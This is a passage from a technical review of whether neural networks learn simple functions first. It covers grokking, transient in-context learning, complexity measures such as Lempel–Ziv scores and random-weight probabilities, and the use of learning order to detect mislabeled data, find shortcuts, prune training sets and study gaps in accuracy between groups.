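A network can also replace a short rule with a long list of memorized labels. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight were the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label, a form of in-context learning. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels, which the paper calls *in-weights learning*.

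To see which strategy a network used, Singh and colleagues tested it on sequences in which they had randomly relabeled the characters, so that only copying would work. Accuracy on these sequences rose early in training and later declined, while the training loss kept falling and the network relied more and more on memorized labels. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

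Copying is a short rule, while matching 1,600 kinds of character to 1,600 arbitrary labels takes about 15,000 bits. Singh and colleagues point out that the order here is the reverse of grokking. In their experiments, a penalty on large weights (weight decay) seemed to prevent the decline in copying. Varma and colleagues suggest their theory explains this too, since copying generalizes and weight decay should favor it when there is enough to memorize.

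When Singh and colleagues made some characters moderately more common than others, copying appeared later and faded more slowly. With an extreme imbalance, copying never appeared, and the network memorized the few common characters that made up most of the data.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) attribute such changes to a tradeoff between how well a strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. In one of their three settings, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of D urns with different mixtures of colors. A general strategy estimates the mixture from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn. A memorizing strategy identifies which of the D known urns the balls came from, which gives better predictions in training but requires storing D mixtures. For middle values of D, transformers used the general strategy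 first and the memorizing one later.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the general strategy takes 100 bits to describe, and the memorizing strategy takes 10,000 bits but saves 0.1 bit on every training sequence. Memorizing gives the shorter total description after 99,000 sequences. If doubling the number of urns doubles the length of the memorizing strategy's description and halves its saving per sequence, the change comes after 398,000 sequences, about four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that the time until the change grows faster than linearly with D.

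Their full model, with three parameters fitted to the data, predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions they left out of the fitting. But a tradeoff between loss and complexity alone can't produce grokking. In modular addition, the rule is shorter than the list and fits the training data equally well, so a learner that weighed only loss and complexity would prefer the rule from the start. To predict the right order, the theory also has to include how quickly gradient descent can build each solution.

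### Does grokking need special settings?

Defenders of the claim that networks learn simple functions first can reply, with good evidence, that grokking is an artifact of unusual training. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularization, and with enough data there was no gap between training and test loss. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to shrink the data sets and enlarge the starting weights to produce grokking on ordinary tasks, and they had seen no clear signs of it in large language models.

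But no single condition seems necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their theory incomplete, and they suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect even without weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in two standard statistical methods, linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image generator, which learned a similar solution using waves.

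The reply works as a limit on the claim, provided researchers can state the limit before training. They could, for example, limit the claim to networks with enough data and small starting weights, since anyone can check those conditions in advance. Excluding networks that grok would make the claim circular again. The reply helps less with transient in-context learning, where the decline appeared across a range of model sizes and kinds of data once training ran long enough.

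### Is memorization simple for the network?

Another reply is that a list of answers is simple for a network even though it is long when written as a program. Berthier and colleagues come close to this view when they say that the relevant notion of complexity corresponds to the order in which training explores the space of models. How simple a function looks does depend on how it is described. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that modular multiplication, which seemed to need waves of every frequency, needs only a few after the numbers are relabeled so that multiplying them becomes adding.

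The reply can be tested with measures of the network rather than of a program. In the transformer trained on addition, the weight norm peaked during memorization and then fell below its starting value, so by this measure the memorizing solution is more complex. It is also more complex by effective rank, which fell when DeMoss and colleagues' regularized networks generalized. The final network in Nanda and colleagues' study maps its hidden units to answers through a matrix of rank about 10, with two dimensions for each frequency.

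The number of effective units also suits the network, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham's theory mainly covers training that starts from small weights, and large starting weights are one cause of grokking. So far, memorization is clearly simpler for these networks only in the sense that they learn it sooner. A measure fixed in advance could still support the reply, such as the number of steps needed before a solution begins to lower the loss, but someone would have to calculate it without watching the training run.

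### What a definition by learning time must specify

The cases don't share one order:

| Case | Used first | Used later | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 30 percent of pairs | List of answers | Rule | Rule |
| Same task, retrained on a small part of the table | Rule | List of answers | Rule, unless the part is tiny |
| Handwritten characters | Copying from context | Memorized labels | Copying |
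| Urns, middle values of D | General strategy | Memorized urns | General strategy |

Anyone who defines simplicity by learning time has to decide what "learned" means in these cases. In Power and colleagues' division run, the network fitted the training half of the table within 1,000 steps but needed about a million to compute the whole operation. Fitting the training half is a poor criterion because it can't distinguish a memorized list from the rule, since both fit that half.

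Defining simplicity by learning order also requires fixing the training conditions, including the amount of data, the starting weights and any weight decay. These can change whether a network first learns the list of memorized answers or the rule for addition modulo 113. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the network learns the list first, so the list counts as simpler even though it fails on new questions. Anyone who accepts this definition then can't explain generalization by saying that networks prefer simple functions.

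Finally, because a network can stop using a function it has learned, the definition needs to record when the network starts using the function, when it stops, and how long researchers trained it. The network in Singh and colleagues' experiment learned to copy early, but a researcher who examined only the last checkpoint would conclude that it had never learned to copy. Nakkiran and colleagues claimed, for the linear phase, that networks keep the simple function they learn early. That is a separate claim about when a network stops using a function.

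## Comparing learning order with measures that need no training

If simplicity is defined by learning time, whether a function counts as simple can depend on the starting weights and the amount of data. Two other measures need no training: how much the list of a function's outputs can be compressed, and how often a network with random weights computes the function. If networks learned functions in the order these measures give, learning order would be good evidence of simplicity in a sense that doesn't depend on training.

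### Compressing a function's answers

To compute a rule's Lempel–Ziv score, Valle Pérez and colleagues list its answers with the strings in numerical order, then cut the list into words from left to right. Each word continues for as long as it repeats something earlier in the list, and ends with the first bit that breaks the repeat. A repeat may overlap itself, so one word can cover a long run of zeros. The table applies this to two rules on four bits, each with 16 answers.

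| Rule | Answers | Words | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0000000011111111 | 0, 00000001, 1111111 | 3 |
| Irregular rule | 0110100010111001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100, 1 | 7 |

The score is log₂ n times the average number of words from reading the list forward and backward, where n is the list's length. Each list has the same number of words in both directions, so the first-bit rule scores 4 × 3 = 12 and the irregular rule scores 4 × 7 = 28. A list of identical answers scores log₂ n.

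With seven bits and 128 answers, the first-bit rule still has three words and scores 21, while the parity of the first three bits has six words and scores 42. An irregular list scores well over 100, so both rules count as simple, although parity scores twice as high. The method can also miss a regularity completely. It scores the digits of π like a random sequence, though a short program can produce them.

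### How often random weights produce a function

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the weights of a small ReLU network 100 million times and recorded which rule on seven bits it computed each time. Some rules appeared many times, and those had low Lempel–Ziv scores. If all 2¹²⁸ rules were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. The network could also compute other rules, since training could fit each of 1,000 rules chosen at random.

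They found that the probability P of a rule with score K stays below a ceiling,

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

with a about 0.38 and b about 0 for this network. The ceiling is about 1 in 250 for the first-bit rule, 1 in 64,000 for parity, and 1 in 10¹⁶ for a rule that scores 140. The idea comes from a theorem about general-purpose computers. If we feed such a computer random bits, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,000 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Networks aren't general-purpose computers, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the version of the argument they use is not fully rigorous.

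Even if a random network is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, it won't necessarily compute a simple function, because there are far more complex ones. Suppose the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, K. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the network is equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions that are 40 bits more complex come up 2⁸ = 256 times as often in total.

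Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the effect of a weaker bias toward simple functions. They used ten-layer tanh networks, which produce simple functions less often when their random initial weights have a larger spread. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings and tested them on the rest. Networks with a large initial spread did much worse on simple targets than those with a small one, and both did poorly on very complex targets. Even with the largest spread, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to outweigh the number of complex functions.

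Mingard and colleagues also prove that the bias toward simple functions disappears in the limit of infinitely many tanh layers and very large weights, where every function is equally likely. Such settings are uncommon in practice, but random weights still favor simple functions only for some network designs. Teney and colleagues' (2024) study of random networks includes designs whose bias is not toward low complexity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that Teney and colleagues found the strength of the bias depends on the activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) and on the weights that rescale a layer's outputs.

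### Do the measures agree with one another?

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on the functions that their random networks produced, and the measures correlated. Besides the Lempel–Ziv score, they used:

- the entropy of the answers, which depends only on how many are 1;
- the number of operations in a short logical formula for the rule;
- *generalization complexity*, which adds the share of one-bit flips that change the answer to the share of two-bit flips that do;
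- a version of the critical sample ratio, the share of strings for which at least one single-bit flip changes the answer.

These measures can still disagree about particular functions. For our two rules on seven bits, they give:

| Measure | First bit | Parity of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Lempel–Ziv score | 21 | 42 |
| Operations in the formula ("and", "or", "not") | 0 | 17 |
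| Generalization complexity | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 |

Two of the five measures do not distinguish the rules, and the other three give parity a score that is anywhere from about twice as high to much higher. The correlation among the measures therefore holds for typical functions from random networks, and a network may learn a highly regular function much sooner or later than one of its scores suggests. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no such comparisons on popular image data sets.

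Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) studied transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They measured sensitivity, which is how much a function's output changes when one input bit is flipped. According to Mingard and colleagues, sensitivity also correlated well with other complexity measures for these networks. With random weights, the networks computed functions that were much less sensitive than functions chosen at random, so the bias toward simple functions isn't limited to the small networks in the Boolean experiments.

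Chang and colleagues show that, when outputs are continuous, sensitivity can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, moving x by 0.1 changes the straight line 10x by 1, but changes the rapidly oscillating function 0.1 sin(10x) by at most 0.1. Sensitivity would therefore rank the straight line as more complex.

Chang and colleagues propose replacing an older sensitivity score with the ratio of a model's response to slow changes across an image to its response to fine detail. They tried both measures on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, after replacing its ReLUs with smoother units. In one version of CLIP, the ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42 as the units became smoother, while the sensitivity score stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. Two measures of complexity can therefore disagree about the same models. The experiment doesn't show which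 is right, because Chang and colleagues assumed that smoother units make a model simpler and judged the measures partly by whether they agreed with that assumption.

### Does the bias come from training or from the architecture?

If random weights already tend to produce simple functions, gradient descent may not need its own bias toward them. Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues attribute the bias to the *parameter–function map*, which maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. They argue that training mostly finds functions produced by a large share of the weight settings that fit the data.

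If 90 percent of the random weight settings that fit the training set compute the same function, the account predicts that about 90 percent of training runs will end at that function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on yes-or-no tasks with images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar data. For each setup, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, usually stopping each one when it first fitted the whole training set. They identified each network's function by its labels on a set of test examples and counted how often each function appeared.

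Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability under random weights with a *Gaussian process*, because guessing weights until they fit the training set would take far too long. As a random network becomes extremely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, which makes the estimate possible. The two probabilities correlated strongly across several network designs and several variants of SGD, including Adam. The probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fitted the training data, and SGD mostly found the few that were most likely. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias.

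An experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues supports the measures that need no training. They started SGD from weights fitted to extra randomly labeled points, and training from there didn't improve accuracy on new data. If SGD were strongly biased toward simple functions wherever it started, it should have moved toward one.

However, the evidence for the parameter–function map has several weaknesses:

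- *Selection.* For one of the two loss functions, Mingard and colleagues estimated probabilities only for functions that training had found. For the other, they compared functions that both methods had found. Either way, the comparison could miss a function that is likely under random weights but that SGD never reaches.
- *Scale.* When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, two estimates can correlate strongly and still differ by a factor of 100 for a particular function.
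- *Width.* A Gaussian process describes a network whose hidden units don't adapt to the data. The 2020 paper itself cites work by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences when they sampled the weights of networks of ordinary width. Staircase functions are another case where adapting the hidden units matters.
- *Stopping time.* Grokking shows that the function a network computes when it first fits the training set can differ from the one it ends with.
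- *Update rule.* A sampler that ignores the update rule can't predict that SGD and a simplified Muon reach different solutions in deep linear networks.

Changing the spread of the starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did in 2023, doesn't settle the question either. It changes how likely each function is before training, but it also changes the path training takes, as the experiments on large starting weights and delayed generalization showed.

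This evidence suggests that the architecture explains much of why networks find functions that generalize, while training affects which of those functions they find and sometimes decides the outcome. Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimizer causes secondary differences. I expect those differences to matter most in the cases this report used to test learning order, since many of them involve small weights, hidden units that adapt, or long training.

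Agreement on the final functions is weak evidence about learning order. Guessing random weights until they fit the data could produce the same final functions as SGD, even though guessing has no learning order.

### Do the measures predict learning time?

Valle Pérez and colleagues come closest to a direct test. The number of training steps needed to fit a function on seven bits rose almost linearly with the function's Lempel–Ziv score. The distance the weights moved also rose. Their explanation for both is that fewer weight settings compute a complex function, so training has to search further. Random guessing would need exponentially more attempts as complexity grew, so the nearly linear rise also shows that gradient descent was more efficient than guessing.

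The result has two limits. First, the target rules came from sampling random weights, so they were all rules that random networks produce fairly readily, and the experiment can't separate compressibility from probability. Second, some simple rules give the same answer for nearly every string. A network can get most of such a rule right by learning a constant, so class balance may explain part of the trend. When Valle Pérez and colleagues tested targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, error on unseen strings still rose with complexity, but that test measured generalization, not learning time.

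Two rules on five bits in the 2023 paper show that equally compressible rules can differ in probability. One rule's answers repeat 0011 eight times, and the other's repeat 1001 eight times. Each list has four words whether read forwards or backwards, so both score 5 × 4 = 20. But the network never produced the second rule in 100 million random samples, and Mingard and colleagues chose it as an example of a simple function that networks have difficulty producing.

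This is because, with the strings in numerical order, 0011 repeated is the rule "is the fourth bit 1?", and 1001 repeated is "are the last two bits equal?". The second is a two-bit parity rule with the answers reversed, so a network should make little progress on it during the linear phase, when it could already learn the first rule. Probability under random weights therefore seems to match learning order better than compression does in this case. Mingard and colleagues didn't report how long networks took to learn the two rules, so this match is a prediction.

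For natural images, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, compared complexity with learning order inside a single network. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, each a pattern of activity that responds to some property of an image. They then tested how well a linear probe could recover each feature from the network's successive layers. The complexity score is

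1 − (average information recovered across the layers).

For example, if probes at four layers recover 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 of the information about a feature that responds to grassy colors, its complexity is 0.025. If they recover 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for a feature that responds to ears, its complexity is 0.7. In the real network, the simple features included detectors for grass, sky and lines, and the complex ones included detectors for ears and other structured parts of objects.

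Fel and colleagues report that simpler features dominated early in training and more complex ones emerged gradually. This agrees with the dynamic version of simplicity bias on a realistic data set. However, their complexity score isn't an a priori measure, because it uses layers from the trained network. A feature that the network can build only from several trained layers will get a high score, and it also can't appear until those layers have learned something useful. The score and the learning order should therefore agree to some extent.

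The scores can also change during training. Fel and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on the network's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on, which lowers their complexity scores. A network can make a feature simpler by using it, so the ranking doesn't meet the condition that it be fixed before training.

### Two ways to disagree

An a priori measure and learning order can rank functions differently. They can also agree on one data set and disagree on another, because only learning order depends on the data. The table shows what affects each measure.

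| Change | Lempel–Ziv score | Probability under random weights | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show some examples more often | Same | Same | Changes |
| Multiply one input by 10 | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Remove the network's bias terms | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Replace the update rule | Same | Same | Changes |

The entries for the first two measures follow from their definitions, and the evidence for the last column is in earlier sections. Probability under random weights depends on some properties of the learner, such as its architecture and the scale of its inputs, but not on how often an example appears, so it can't account for any part of learning order that comes from frequency.

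Researchers have measured some cases where learning order and a measure that needs no training rank functions differently. In modular addition, the network learns the list of answers before the rule, although the rule is much shorter. Researchers have also measured a difference in how often random weights produce the two five-bit rules. The claim that a staircase is easier to learn than its last term alone, although the staircase has a longer description, rests on a conjecture, a proof for a special class of targets, and simulations.

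Evidence for the second kind of disagreement is less direct. In deep linear networks, making two components equally strong removes the order in which the network learns them, without changing their rank. Hermann and colleagues found that amplifying a cue in the data can change which of two equally simple cues a network uses, but they measured the trained network and not its learning order. The Boolean experiments used a uniform set of strings, so they don't show how a change in frequency would alter the ranking.

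A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could train small networks on the two five-bit rules, record how long the networks take to learn each one, and repeat the runs with some strings shown ten times as often as others. The Lempel–Ziv scores and the probabilities under random weights would stay the same, so any change in the learning order would have to come from the data.

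## What learning order has been used to predict

Learning order can be informative even if it doesn't match any complexity measure fixed in advance. Geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch which, and the ranking also helps predict wear, because harder minerals tend to wear down more slowly. Similarly, defining simplicity by learning order is informative if it supports correct predictions about things other than learning order, as the third of the four conditions requires.

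Researchers have used learning order to find mislabeled examples and misleading cues, and to decide which training data to keep. Each use depends on an assumption about what networks learn first. Because these assumptions differ, researchers looking for wrong labels discount the examples that a network learns late, while those looking for misleading cues give them extra weight.

### Finding mislabeled examples

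Using learning order to find wrong labels assumes that a network fits correct labels before wrong ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 40 percent of the labels. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but it later memorized their wrong labels.

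They prove that a linear classifier also learns from the correct labels before memorizing the wrong ones when the two classes form well-separated clouds and there are nearly as many input features as examples. Suppose that 80 percent of the labels are right. At the start, the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half, so every example changes the weights by about the same amount. The average change points toward the right boundary and is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times as large as it would be if every label were right. Once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 95 percent, a correctly labeled example has an error of 0.05 and a mislabeled one an error of 0.95. The mislabeled examples then contribute 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the average error, compared with 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the correctly labeled ones, and the classifier begins to memorize the wrong labels.

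This classifier is linear throughout, so its number of linear pieces never rises. It learns the correct labels first because they are in the majority and consistent with one another. Successfully using learning order to find wrong labels is therefore not evidence that networks learn simple functions first.

The simplest way to use this effect is to stop training before memorization begins. Another is to train only on examples with a small loss, but Liu, Razavian and colleagues point out that these are mostly easy examples, which produce small gradients and may not be varied enough. Their own method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

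λ × average of log(1 − p·t),

where p is the network's list of class probabilities for an example, t is a running average of its earlier lists, and λ sets the strength. When the network confidently repeats its earlier answer, p·t is close to 1 and the logarithm is very negative, so the penalty rewards the network for keeping its early answers.

The penalty raised test accuracy from 81.9 to 89.2 percent with 40 percent of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, and from 53.8 to 73.9 percent with 80 percent changed. Clothing1M has a million photographs from shopping websites, with an estimated 38.5 percent of labels wrong. The gain there was smaller, from 69.1 to 72.9 percent. Real mistakes may be harder to separate from correct labels because they aren't random. If most of the wolves in a data set were labeled "dog", for example, a network would learn the wrong label early.

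The method also fails for rare but valid examples. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored images by the size of the network's error a few epochs into training. The images with the largest errors included mislabeled ones and objects seen from odd angles or against unusual backgrounds. If a data set has one photograph of a hairless cat, a network will probably learn it as late as a dog mislabeled "cat". Discarding it would make the network less accurate on other hairless cats. Paul and colleagues therefore advise caution about removing such examples without a validation set, a separate set of labeled examples for checking the result.

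Baldock and colleagues try to separate the kinds of difficulty by measuring an image's prediction depth twice, once when it is in the training set and once when it is held out. An image looks mislabeled if networks settle early on another class when it is held out, but need many layers to reach the given label when they train on it. Ambiguous images need many layers in both cases. The hairless cat could still look mislabeled, because the test only shows that an image resembles another class.

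In language models, late learning can be a poor sign of wrong labels. Gao and colleagues took the 40 percent of preference pairs with the highest held-out loss, a close stand-in for late learning, and swapped the labels on the better and worse answers. If most of these pairs had been mislabeled, the swap should have helped, but training on the swapped pairs still lowered the model's performance.

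### Finding shortcuts

Methods for finding shortcuts assume that a misleading cue is easier to learn than the genuine one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when this holds by coloring handwritten digits so that color matched the digit in 99 percent of training images. On test images in which color and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the digit got 50.3 percent right, while one trained without the color bias got 96.4 percent. When they trained a network to name the color, with the digit as the misleading cue, it got 99.97 percent right.

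The training curves differed too. When color was the misleading cue, the loss on images with the usual color quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell. When the roles were reversed, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

Their method trains two networks at once. The first uses a loss that gives more weight to examples it already gets right, which strengthens its early preferences. The second weights each example by

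L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on it. Suppose the second network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5. If the first gives it 0.9, the weight is 0.13, and if the first gives it 0.01, the weight is 0.87. The second network therefore learns mostly from the examples that the first gets wrong. When color matched the digit in 99.5 percent of training images, this raised accuracy on the unbiased test from 35.3 to 63.4 percent.

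*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one network for a limited number of epochs, lists the training examples it misclassifies, and then trains a new network with those examples repeated many times. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The table compares the result with a method that uses the group label of every training example.

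| Task and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | All group labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird, from background | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair color, from gender | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Contradictory sentences, from negation words | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments, from mentions of a demographic group | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

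The gains are large, but the list of misclassified examples is only a rough guide to where the shortcut fails. In the bird data, the list contained 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1 percent of it. It also contained many waterbirds on water, where the background is a correct cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are only 23 percent of the training images. If so, the examples the method selects depend on how frequent a class is, as well as on how easy the misleading cue is to learn.

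The method also needs outside information about the groups. The researchers chose settings such as the stopping epoch by checking worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice scored 62.5 percent on the worst group of birds and 40.6 percent on the worst group of faces, both below the table's figures for ordinary training. *Learning from Failure* fell to 44.1 and 24.4 percent. On the bird data, the best stopping point was between 40 and 60 epochs, so an early network's mistakes identify the shortcut only if someone knows when to stop training.

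Wrong labels would cause another problem. Waterbirds on land are about 1 percent of the bird photographs. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong and the first network hadn't yet memorized them, the list would contain about five mislabeled images for each waterbird on land. The second network's extra training would then go mostly to mislabeled images.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use prediction depth to detect shortcuts. They first measured the average depth for each of several kinds of image. They then stacked pairs of images, with the genuine cue below and a misleading cue, perfectly reliable in training, above. They tested the network with the upper image blanked out, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

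| Misleading image (depth) | Genuine image (depth) | Accuracy from the genuine image alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5) | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

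The networks used the genuine cue whenever it had the lower depth. They ignored it in two of the three other pairs, and results for the third varied widely between runs. This is a real prediction, because the ranking came from one kind of image at a time and correctly indicated which cue a network would use when both were available. But the ranking depends on the learner. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position misleads a fully connected network but not a network designed to ignore position.

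They also applied the method to chest X-rays from patients with and without a collapsed lung. Many of the patients had already received a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. The network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94 percent of the time if the sick patient had a drain, but only 74 percent otherwise. After one epoch, the network's answers for many images were already settled in its early layers. Maps of the image regions behind those answers showed drains and other irrelevant marks.

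Such a peak at low depth is suspicious only if the task should be hard, so someone has to judge the task's difficulty before treating the peak as a warning. Murali and colleagues were suspicious because radiologists find a collapsed lung difficult to detect. For a task such as naming a digit's color, the genuine cue is easy, so an early peak would be harmless.

### Choosing which training data to keep

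Data selection is based on the assumption that a network learns little from examples it quickly gets right, since it can learn the same thing from many similar examples. To test this, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for a few epochs and averaged their errors on each example, measuring error as the distance between a network's probabilities and the correct answer. For three classes with the first one correct, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an error of √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37, while 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 1.21.

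Paul and colleagues trained new networks on only the half of CIFAR-10 that had the largest errors early in training, and these networks did as well as networks trained on all of it. For CIFAR-100, they could remove a quarter of the images with little or no loss of accuracy. Error scores from one network design also worked for choosing another design's training examples. These results show that early learning predicts which examples a different network will need.

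When the training set was small, leaving out the very hardest examples improved accuracy. When training on 40 percent of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the images with the largest errors, and it left out more when 10 percent of the labels were random. Accuracy dropped sharply under extreme pruning, perhaps because whole types of object were missing from the remaining images.

The published version of the paper also reported that a related score, the size of an example's gradient, worked even before training began. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug but confirmed the paper's other findings. Paul and colleagues withdrew the claim. A score from an untrained network would not have depended on learning order, but the scores became useful only after a few epochs of training.

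Whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a linear classifier, where hard examples are those close to the true boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and 1,000 examples are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. The two closest to 0 locate the boundary to within 0.002. Ten random examples locate it less precisely, because the nearest ones on either side of 0 are about 0.36 apart on average.

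But when a classifier has many inputs, a few examples near the boundary give little information about the boundary's overall direction. According to the theory, it is therefore better to keep the hardest examples when there are many examples per weight and the easiest when there are few. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that Toneva and colleagues and Paul and colleagues missed it because those groups began with large data sets.

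Sorscher and colleagues also compared ten ways of scoring examples on ImageNet, and most did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods based on such scores are generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of the data or less, where accuracy drops significantly.

Gao and colleagues' 2025 results support removing hard examples in preference training. They trained four language models on only the easiest 50 or 60 percent of answer pairs, and all four did better than when trained on every pair. Showing the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little further difference, so the gain came from leaving out the hard ones. Their method raised the win rate by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary preference training on a standard test in which a judge compares two models' answers.

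The best share of data to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion. This seems to conflict with the theory for linear classifiers, because a larger model has fewer examples per weight and so, on a simple reading, should need more of the easy examples, not fewer. The theory may not apply to these models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, but it does show that the amount of data alone doesn't determine which examples to drop.

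### Unequal performance in balanced data

Learning easy examples first can also hurt groups of people whose images are harder for a model. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied data in which every group had the same number of examples and no group was associated with a particular label. They trained networks on each group separately, then on both groups together, and measured the gap in test accuracy between the groups each time. The *amplification factor* is the gap after joint training divided by the gap after separate training. If one group reaches 95 percent with separate training and the other 85, a factor of 1.19 means that joint training widens the gap from 10 points to 11.9.

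In tasks they built from pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the factor was 1.19 for an 18-layer ResNet and 0.84 for LeNet, a small and much older convolutional network. LeNet's lower factor isn't clearly an advantage, since its accuracy was poor overall. The ResNet fitted the harder group's training images more slowly. It eventually fitted both groups perfectly, but the gap on new images remained.

They found similar effects in photographs of people and homes. For an age-guessing task, they gave each racial group the same number of faces and the same mix of ages. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labeled Black, and joint training widened the gap with all but one of the other groups. Joint training narrowed the gaps between faces labeled white and the other groups. For photographs of household objects, it widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and every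 other quarter.

The experiments show that joint training can widen a gap, but they don't isolate the cause. Bell and Sagun attribute the widening to simplicity bias, but joint training also makes one network combine two tasks, which may interfere with each other. They measure difficulty by accuracy after separate training, so the measure depends on the model. They tried to predict which pairs of classes would be hard from the distance between the class averages, which can be computed without training, but the fit was close to zero.

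Amplification was greatest early in training, at about 1.2, and later settled slightly above 1. Early stopping, which protects a network from wrong labels, can therefore widen the gap between groups. Dropping hard examples could also widen it if more of them come from one group. Bell and Sagun narrowed the gaps for faces labeled Black by adding more of those faces to the training data, even though this left the data unbalanced. Showing the network the existing ones twice as often helped less.
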